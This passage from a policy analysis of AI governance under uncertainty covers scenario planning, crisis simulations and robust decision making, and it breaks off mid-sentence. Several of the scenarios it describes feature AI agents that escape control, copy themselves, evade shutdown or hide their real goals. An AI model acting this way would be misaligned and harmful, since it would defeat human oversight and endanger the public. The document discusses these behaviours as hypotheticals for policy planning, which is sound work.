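When people expect different futures, each group has reason to block the others' bills. Republicans in Congress have wanted a federal law to override state AI rules. Before the 2026 elections, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explained that they would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate and said they would most likely fail. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Much of the early argument was about its limits on state law, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

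Disagreement only partly explains this gridlock. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May that Congress had not passed even the measures both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a system in which too many people can stop a bill, and say it tempts presidents to act alone.

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Ball feared that the order's classified testing of models could become a de facto licensing system. Later in 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When criteria are unspecified, companies cannot plan for them, and outsiders cannot tell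 how officials expect AI to develop.

Each side can also pick assumptions that lead to the answer it wants. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a simple model to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones:

months left = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is how many times faster programmers work with AI today, *U* is the speed-up at which the company would make that choice, and *D* is the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and 5 for *D*, which put the choice about 21 months after mid-2026. Staff at Anthropic estimated their own speed-up at about 4 in an April survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The lowest figure from METR's study, 1.04, would lengthen it to 44 months. A lobbyist for emergency powers could cite the survey and an opponent could cite the study, and both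 would have real evidence. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

Company forecasts need similar care. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most in AI often predict AGI soonest, so their spending is weak independent evidence for their predictions.

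A new government can replace both an AI policy and the assumptions behind it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares the speeches of two American vice presidents at international AI summits. Kamala Harris promised in 2023 to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while JD Vance said in 2025, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Such reversals are especially damaging to measures that take years to build, because a successor who thinks the danger is imaginary can cancel them before they are ready.

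Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should try to establish what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Scientific agreement would not guarantee stable policy, since Trump has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The adversarial collaboration also gives reason to doubt that AI researchers would reach a consensus on the largest risks. But IPCC reports do not require a consensus, because they set out competing interpretations where their authors disagree and use standard terms for how likely each claim is. Similar reports on AI would at least make it harder for a minister to present a convenient assumption as settled science.

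## How have written scenarios been used to test AI policy?

Planners test a policy by writing a set of scenarios and asking how it would work in each. People can do this even if they expect different futures. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it well known in the 1970s.

Scenario writers start by choosing the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. Suppose they choose whether AI can do most office work by 2030 and whether anyone can download the best models. Two possible answers to each question give four combinations, but nine such questions would give 512, so the writers discard combinations that are contradictory or seem implausible and group similar ones together. Futures researchers call this *morphological analysis*. The writers then turn the remaining combinations into stories about how the world gets there from today. To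 test a policy, officials ask whether it would still work in each story, who would gain or lose from it, and what they would have to change.

### Britain's five futures

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, began its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit. For its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), more than 70 experts helped to identify 27 uncertainties and sort them into five groups. The office took two extreme outcomes for each group, which gave 32 combinations, and cut these to 13 by checking which outcomes could plausibly occur together. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

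The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the earlier scenarios in June 2026. The office now treats job losses as a separate uncertainty, because firms may use AI widely without dismissing many people. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The scores cover the range it considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI well ahead of today's.

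| Future | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Jobs displaced | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but free models nearly match the best commercial ones, and criminals use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote jobs. In Augmented Growth, people stay in charge of most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every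 mental task, and the leading system hides its real goals while controlling critical infrastructure.

The office left British government action out of all five futures so that departments could add their own. A story that already included a licensing law, for example, could not be used to test what such a law would change. The omission makes the futures look worse than they probably would be, because Britain is unlikely to do nothing until 2030. The 2024 set also deliberately excluded any mostly favourable future, and the office added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to restore some balance. Other governments do act in the stories. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have joined a partnership with the US government, so an American official would find some of Washington's main choices already made.

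Departments can stress-test a policy against all five scenarios, work backwards from a future they want, or add a shock and see whether their plans would still work. One suggested shock is that safety checks agreed with AI companies fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything it might do.

The duty to report an escaped AI agent, and the emergency team to deal with it, can illustrate how a stress test works. In the Slow Burn scenario, the team has little to do, since agents mostly cause trouble by deleting emails or falling for hackers' tricks. In Open Frontier, agents that have slipped out of control run many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. Anyone can run a downloaded model, so a duty that covers only developers would miss many escapes. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the AI and much of Britain's computing is elsewhere in Europe,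 so the team could not shut an agent down without foreign help. In Take-Off, the company reports nothing because the system has hidden its intentions and each incident looks minor. The measure would work much as planned only in Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards. The test suggests extending the duty to cloud providers and organisations that run models, making agreements with other governments in advance, and letting investigators inspect a company before it reports a problem.

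None of the five scenarios also shows very capable AI spreading slowly, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in every scenario where capability scores 3 or more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that this could be wrong. A department planning a large retraining programme would therefore need to write an extra scenario to see what happens if employers barely use the new systems.

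The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set for its own work. It assumed advanced AI, used three scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI experts about what each would mean for patients and staff. This kept the exercise manageable, but left out scenarios that would show which spending might be wasted if progress slowed, or how hospitals would cope with the cyberattacks in Open Frontier.

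There is little public evidence that the scenarios have changed a policy. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that departments have used the first set to stress-test policies. Neither her foreword nor the account of the health department's work includes an example of a decision that changed as a result. Departments may have changed plans without announcing it. They could find out how much the exercise helps by writing down their plan beforehand and comparing it with the one they adopt afterwards.

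### Other ways of choosing futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight futures on a two-axis grid. One axis is whether one actor or several develop AGI. The other has four outcomes, in which the United States grows stronger, its adversaries grow stronger, both grow weaker, or development stops. In "The New '90s", for example, a single American-led effort puts the United States ahead, and in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", war stops development.

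Using a grid to plan scenarios makes writers consider combinations they might not have thought of, but it leaves out any factor that is not on an axis. The axes in Pavel and colleagues' grid also overlap, since a country's power affects who can develop AGI. Pavel and colleagues revised their scenarios after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and warn that the scenarios may overlook the same things those experts do. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so their scenarios cannot be used to test a policy for a world where AI progress stalls.

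The scenarios include no specific policy recommendations, but each lists its assumptions. The scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads assumes that allies will help keep advanced chips from China and that developers will be able to control AGI. Officials can check whether such assumptions still hold, which is more practical than waiting to see whether a whole scenario comes true.

Scenario sets with many variables can cover more possibilities, but their writers have to discard far more combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could at least triple the speed of AI research. It discarded some of the 512 combinations as self-contradictory and others as unrealistic, including a full US–China arms race without AI that can automate research. A critic could object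 that governments might start racing before such AI exists because they expect it.

It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. They were left out because misuse seemed more important for policy and to keep the set small, not because they seemed unlikely. A ban on powerful open models will therefore look better in this set than in a fuller one.

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five stories with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI progress is slowing by 2027 when one company makes a last, huge attempt to train a better model. In one ending, the attempt disappoints, investors lose money, and society gets time to adapt to useful but limited AI. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a free model of similar power, and a group removes the free model's safeguards without making it weaker. A wave of automated hacking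 follows. Because the endings share a beginning, readers can see which event separates them.

Canada's government tried a smaller set of scenarios with its security officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day workshop that their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030, which differed in how capable AI was, whether people could control it, and how many actors led its development. The futures ranged from a stall in AI progress to a "rogue" superintelligence.

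Three of the workshop's five futures contain superintelligence, because the organisers chose scenarios that would show neglected security risks. That choice partly determined the main recommendation, which is that governments prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The recommendation may still be sensible, since security planners are supposed to consider bad cases. The suggested responses also differ greatly between futures. If AI progress stalls, governments should promote adoption, but to avoid a rogue superintelligence they should cooperate to prevent anyone from building one. The workshop could not show how to do both before anyone knows which future is coming.

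One fair objection to testing policies with written scenarios is that the writers choose the futures, and writing them more carefully will not fix this. Officials can reduce the problem by testing a policy against another team's scenarios, or by asking someone who dislikes the policy to write one in which it fails. Analysts can also generate thousands of futures by computer, although people still have to choose what the computer varies.

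### Do the sets point to the same measures?

International cooperation comes up most often. The 2024 British set listed it as a "low regret" area, along with reducing bias in AI and teaching people to use AI safely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it essential in all three of their superintelligence futures, and the most hopeful future for democracies in the RAND set also relies on it. But the kind of cooperation differs. The British office wanted a global approach to AI, the Canadian workshop report calls for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, and in the RAND story the United States and its allies work together to deny China chips. Denying chips to a country could make it harder to reach a safety agreement with it.

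The Canadian report and the Centre for Future Generations both favour stronger cyber defences, better ways to keep AI under control, and limits on how much power AI gives to a few people or companies.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams consulted some of the same people and may have converged on those people's worries. The Centre for Future Generations' expert group included Cass-Beggs, da Mota, two of *AI 2027*'s authors, and a RAND manager whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Two other contributors to the Centre's scenarios later advised the British office on its 2026 set.

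### Working back from a good future

*Backcasting* starts from a future people want and works back to the steps that could lead there. It resembles the reasoning from an escaped AI agent back to a reporting duty, but it starts from a success.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They imagined living in 2045 in one of two good futures. In one, an AI tool helps people govern themselves through direct democracy. In the other, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who have not. The participants then had to explain how the world had got there, starting with the most important actions between 2025 and 2030.

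The organisers also gave participants case studies of how electricity, labour-saving machines and monopolies had changed societies in the 19th and early 20th centuries, to keep the stories realistic and remind them how much a society can change. The discussion led to fairly general ideas, such as more flexible regulation, attention to monopolies and international cooperation.

People want different futures, and many would not choose to live among AI-enhanced neighbours, but Lempert and colleagues argue that the exercise can still identify present policies that fit several people's hopes. Their trial supports this only weakly, because most participants already had ties to the organisers, who had also supplied the futures. The organisers suggest that participants write their own futures next time and that someone formally measure whether the history helps.

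### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as single stories

The AI Futures Project puts most of its effort into one path, described in far more detail. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and says that it does not recommend the events it describes. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it a "forecast scenario" and reports Kokotajlo's prediction that AI will be better than people at everything by about the end of 2027. Because *AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a scenario, readers can judge it by whether its events happen.

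In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends a plan that it does not expect governments to adopt, and predicts what would happen if they did. In the story, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the plan "a wish list".

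The AI Futures Project argues for this much detail because it thinks most AI policies fail what it calls *scenario scrutiny*, a test in which someone tries to write a detailed, believable story where the policy succeeds. Someone testing "an international agreement on AI", which sounds reasonable in the abstract, would have to decide who inspects the data centres, what happens when an inspector finds a hidden one, and why China signed. The group prefers working through such steps to relying on abstractions. Writing them out also lets critics challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with a vague proposal.

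A single written scenario can be too easy a test of a plan. The same people write the plan and the reactions to it, so they may portray China as more cooperative than it would be. In crisis simulations, other people play the rivals and can refuse to cooperate. Another limitation is that scenario scrutiny tests whether a plan could succeed, but a government also needs to know how much harm the plan would do if it failed, or if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

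Detail can also mislead readers about how likely a scenario is. Each added event makes a story less likely but often makes it more convincing. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario included the first group's event and so could not be more likely.

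The opposite mistake is also common. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A detailed story can get officials to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, but it doesn't show how seriously they should take it. The British office and the Centre for Future Generations give no likelihoods for their scenarios. This avoids false precision but leaves readers to guess, perhaps from how vivid each story is.

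### Do scenarios lead to better decisions than forecasts?

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared how scenarios and forecasts affect people's decisions. Participants had to recommend a fishery management strategy that would meet several goals despite great uncertainty. Some used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, while others used one that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

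That result supports using scenarios to look for robust measures, but it does not show that scenarios improve decisions in general, because attention to the worst case can make people overly cautious when that case is very unlikely. Analysts could also calculate how each fishing strategy would perform, whereas such calculations are disputed for AI laws. The experiment examined which strategy people chose, so it did not test whether scenarios would help officials with opposed views of AI to agree.

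Scenarios can also make people worse at judging probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to consider detailed scenarios, including ones about the possible break-up of Canada. Afterward, many gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The experts who were usually better forecasters were especially prone to this, because they could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen.

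One remedy is to use scenarios to identify possibilities and forecasts to estimate how likely they are. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried this in a workshop that started from four possible states of the world in 2030. Experienced forecasters and subject experts then made probability forecasts to work out which actions would do most to make a good future more likely. The workshop had no comparison group using only one method, so it cannot show that the combination works better.

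### Can a scenario change the future it describes?

A published scenario may help bring about the events it describes. An official who reads several stories about an AI race with China may decide that a race is inevitable and start funding one. A scenario can also prevent the events it describes. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow down, its timetable would turn out wrong partly because people had believed it.

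Scenarios can influence the public, which is a reason to publish more than one and to include some in which governments cooperate. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask whether their proposal makes any of its five scenarios more likely. Keeping scenarios secret would limit their influence on the public, but it would also stop outsiders from finding gaps, such as the lack of one in which capable AI spreads slowly.

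Written scenarios may have influenced AI policy, but so far that influence is hard to measure. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but the administration still opposed robust regulation in November 2026. Officials also read many other things, and those who already fear an AI race may be the most likely to read a scenario about one.

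## What have crisis simulations shown about preparing for advanced AI?

Unlike an official reading a written scenario, participants in a crisis simulation have to make decisions. They take on roles, receive incomplete news of an emergency and have to recommend a response within a set time. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises apply this method to advanced AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier exercises, from the 1990s, in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced an imaginary crisis involving attacks on information systems. Before those exercises, RAND had used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

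### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Usually, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario does not mention stays as it is today. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss the options their imaginary staff have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first decision. Some groups also work out what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent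 it or limit the damage.

Notetakers record the questions that were central to the discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had written. RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs to identify possible tasks for the present. For example, if players want to disconnect the most vulnerable power stations but do not know which those are, the government could survey the stations now, pay for manual controls, and write a plan that names who can order a disconnection.

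Rich Girven, one of the organisers, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios in a year. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says the number is in the hundreds. The four sets of results below cover 46 of these exercises.

### Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

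Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times in 2025. In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker in the first week could ruin the response in the second week.

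Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences. But all four groups doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. Private companies own most of them, some come from abroad, and the players did not know which were vulnerable. Some players wanted off switches built physically into the machines, in case the attackers controlled the software. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

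One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communication networks the players relied on to coordinate. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

The scenario starts after every early safeguard against an escaped agent has failed. The players might have learned who the attacker was a week sooner if the developer had been required to report escapes and had noticed that its agents were missing.

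### A race, a pandemic and an economic crisis

In Two Moonshots, US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has passed a test, claims that this amounts to AGI, and asks for government support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an important advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

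Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back, while those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Acting as officials in a crisis did not settle the disagreements that divide researchers, but it did show that players needed to know whether the company's claim was true and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

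In the Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these exercises with 119 participants. Players debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made an existing one worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. A government could fund these without resolving either debate, because doctors need early warning of a new virus no matter how it was made.

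In November 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues published results from 26 games about an economic crisis and the roles of business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers so fast that existing safety nets would not cope. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. A game can test whether officials have a plan for rapid job losses, but not how fast jobs will disappear, because its designers set the crisis in advance.

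*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises to suggest how companies and other organisations could prepare under present law, without relying on governments. A small firm could make one executive responsible for AI, list where the firm uses it, and set out how staff can override it. Insurers and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business.

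### The same method in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded the model's developer. Acting against the developer therefore meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they had promoted as a national asset.

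The officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had gained by dealing with a single company.

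### Preparations that recur

Several gaps appeared in more than one kind of crisis:

| Preparation | What it would let officials do | Where players asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who can examine an AI system quickly | Identify an attacker or check a company's claims | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Europe |
| Working arrangements with AI companies | Get information and technical help during a crisis | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Europe |
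| Monitoring of new threats | Learn about foreign AI projects or a new virus early | Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift |
| Stronger defences for critical infrastructure | Keep essential services running during an attack | Robot Insurgency, Europe |
| Channels to other governments | Coordinate within days | Robot Insurgency, Europe |
| Plans for informing the public | Give people specific instructions | Robot Insurgency, Europe |

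The case for government experts is the strongest, because players needed them to deal with rogue agents, a race with China and ordinary criminals. Someone who thinks rogue agents are unrealistic could still want these experts to help deal with criminals.

But the exercises' findings overlap partly because of the method. RAND helped design all of the exercises, and its American notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans each time, so they are likely to find some. Players can also ask for capabilities without having to budget for them. If the organisers gave them a fixed budget, they would have to choose between, say, more AI experts and backup power for hospitals, and the results would be more useful to a finance ministry.

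### Intelligence Rising

Everyone in RAND's American exercises plays on the same side, and the script determines what China or the rogue AI does. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, other players control the rivals and can lie, steal or refuse to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the game.

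Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. All four are trying to develop "radically transformative AI", the most advanced kind in the game. In each turn, a team divides its research effort between areas of AI and takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from proposing a treaty to hacking a rival. A government that uses both actions on a dispute over Taiwan therefore has none left for AI safety. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do, and can keep their choices secret.

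A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Company teams tended to stress safety when talking to governments and neglect it in private. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their home governments, and the bloc losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

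Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but players found it hard to trust each other even after signing an agreement, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that a successful agreement would have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if such a guarantee were in place. They also became much more worried about war.

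These conclusions come from three people who helped design the game, judged what the players' actions achieved and then wrote the paper. They had filled-in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also start the teams in something like a race, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the number of games that ended in war doesn't show how likely a real war is. The difficulty of trusting an agreement is a more useful finding, because governments can work on ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its promises.

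### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies have taken part in government exercises since at least June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, where more than 50 experts from governments and companies practised sharing information during a simulated AI security incident. The US cybersecurity agency did not disclose what the incident was.

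By October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for how the public and politicians might turn against them after a disaster, according to Curi (2026) in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The disaster they considered most likely was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

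Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on briefing members of Congress. The executives think AI regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. If Congress has no drafts of its own by then, it may start from the companies' drafts, as Kingdon's idea of policy windows suggests. Because the exercises are private, outsiders cannot tell whether they have also revealed dangers that the government should know about.

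Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news media treat crisis scenarios as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people would prepare only for something likely. Lawson has seen the same pattern in 30 years of American debate about cybersecurity, with repeated predictions of inevitable catastrophe and public panic. The insiders may still be right, but the fact that people rehearse a disaster does not show that it is likely. Lawson's objection applies less to RAND's findings about missing plans, because a government can lack a plan for an attack even if the attack is unlikely.

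### How far to trust the results

Simulations are good at finding gaps in preparation, and officials can check the findings afterwards. If experienced players cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, officials can ask the relevant agencies whether a rule exists. Sometimes there will be a rule, and the only gap is that the players did not know about it.

That is more likely when few of the players have held the jobs they are playing. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one group had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. A junior analyst playing the defence secretary may not know what the Pentagon can already do. RAND also chose many of its players because they worked on AI or were interested in it, so they may have taken the scenario more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

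The designers' choices affect the findings too. Players cared so much about identifying the attacker partly because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. But players favoured responses that ruled each other out without being told to, and that result would matter in any real attack of unknown origin. The designers chose loss of control as the subject because the harm could be very large, though they acknowledged that how it would happen is unclear. Running the exercise more than four times would not show how likely it is.

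The published exercises do not show whether a policy would work. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players either a way to identify the attacker quickly or better-protected infrastructure, and see how the discussion changes. To measure the effect, they would need to assign similar groups at random to play with or without the new capability and keep everything else the same, whereas they made small changes to the scenario between the first four runs. Even then, the comparison would show only how the capability affected players' decisions, because whoever writes the scenario decides whether the capability works.

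Agreement among players may not last outside the simulation either. All four Robot Insurgency groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. A real official who proposed one would have to defend it to Congress, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan. RAND could interview players six months later to find out whether they still supported the idea and whether anyone had acted on it.

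Even when a simulation finds a real gap, the government may not close it in time. In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana spent several days planning for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They identified many of the problems the city would face, but they had not finished the plans when Katrina struck 13 months later.

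## How does robust decision making compare policies across many futures?

In *robust decision making*, a method that RAND researchers began to develop in the 1990s, analysts use a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas a written scenario or a crisis exercise tests it in a handful. The analysts look for the conditions in which the plan fails, and the people responsible for it then decide whether to change it. The aim is to find a *robust measure*, which does acceptably well in many different futures, even if it may not be the best in any of them.

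### Agreeing on the choice instead of the forecast

In most policy analysis, people first agree on assumptions about the future and then pick the option that does best under them, which Kalra and colleagues call an "agree-on-assumptions" process. Their cost-benefit test of the New Orleans flood defences, for example, gave no result until someone had chosen a discount rate and a probability for the hurricane. Because the assumptions determine the result, people may argue over them indefinitely, or settle on a plan that suits one forecast and fails badly under another.

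Even short-range forecasts by specialists are less reliable than the specialists think. Every year, a Federal Reserve survey asks economists for a range they are 90% sure will contain the next year's economic growth. Growth should fall outside that range about one year in ten, but between 1993 and 2010 it did so in six of 18 years.

An "agree-on-decisions" process reverses the order. Analysts test each option under everyone's assumptions, and the parties try to agree only on which option to choose. Kalra and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary local government that has to manage a forested river basin to prevent floods downstream and supply water to farmers. It consults four experts. Expert A thinks the future will look like the past. Experts B and C both expect more demand for timber, but B expects more rain and C expects less. Expert D expects less rain and international pressure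 to plant trees.

The usual approach would require the four experts to agree on one forecast, and they have no good way to do that. The government can instead test its three candidate plans in all four futures. Expert B can then accept a plan that works in a wet future without conceding that the future may be dry.

### The steps of an analysis

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require licences for releasing powerful AI models. Analysts would start by asking the people with a stake in the decision what they want to achieve, what options they would consider and what they are unsure about. The goals might include preventing deaths, keeping growth high and stopping one company from dominating. The uncertainties might include how soon AI can automate research and how often officials would spot a dangerous model. The analysts also need a set of equations, called a model, that links each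 option to its results.

The computer then calculates how each option would perform under many combinations of assumptions. Ten uncertainties with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, so analysts usually take a sample that covers the whole range.

Next, analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. An algorithm searches for a short description, such as "AI automates research before 2030 and officials miss half of the dangerous models", that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Analysts can then use the plan's failures to identify which uncertainties matter most, whereas writers of ordinary scenarios have to decide this beforehand.

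The parties can then revise the plan to deal with its weak points. Kalra and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, such as making a decision easier to reverse. A city that bans building on land that may flood can lift the ban later, but it can't easily remove houses once they are built. Another way is to add a safety margin while it is cheap. In 2008, water managers in Copenhagen designed drains for 70% more runoff than the city had at the time, because enlarging pipes costs little at the design stage and a lot after they are installed. Planners can also shorten a commitment, as foresters do when they plant species that they can harvest sooner. Similarly, a licensing law could expire after three years unless parliament renewed it.

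Finally, the analysts show what each improvement would cost and which failures would remain. If nobody likes the trade-off, the parties go back to the beginning with new options. Kalra and colleagues want the officials, not the computer, to choose the policy after debating whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

### Regret, minimax regret and satisficing

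Analysts need some way to score an option across futures without giving each future a probability. One way is to measure *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the future that arrives. If *L*(*a*, *f*) is the loss from option *a* in future *f*, then:

regret *R*(*a*, *f*) = *L*(*a*, *f*) − the smallest loss that any option has in *f*

In the forest example, Kalra and colleagues score each plan's net value from −4 to +4. Plan 1 is best in Expert A's future, but in Expert B's wet future it scores −2 because of erosion and floods, while Plan 2 scores 3. Choosing Plan 1 and getting Expert B's future therefore has a regret of 3 − (−2) = 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1.

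Under the *minimax regret* rule, planners find each option's largest regret and choose the option for which this is smallest:

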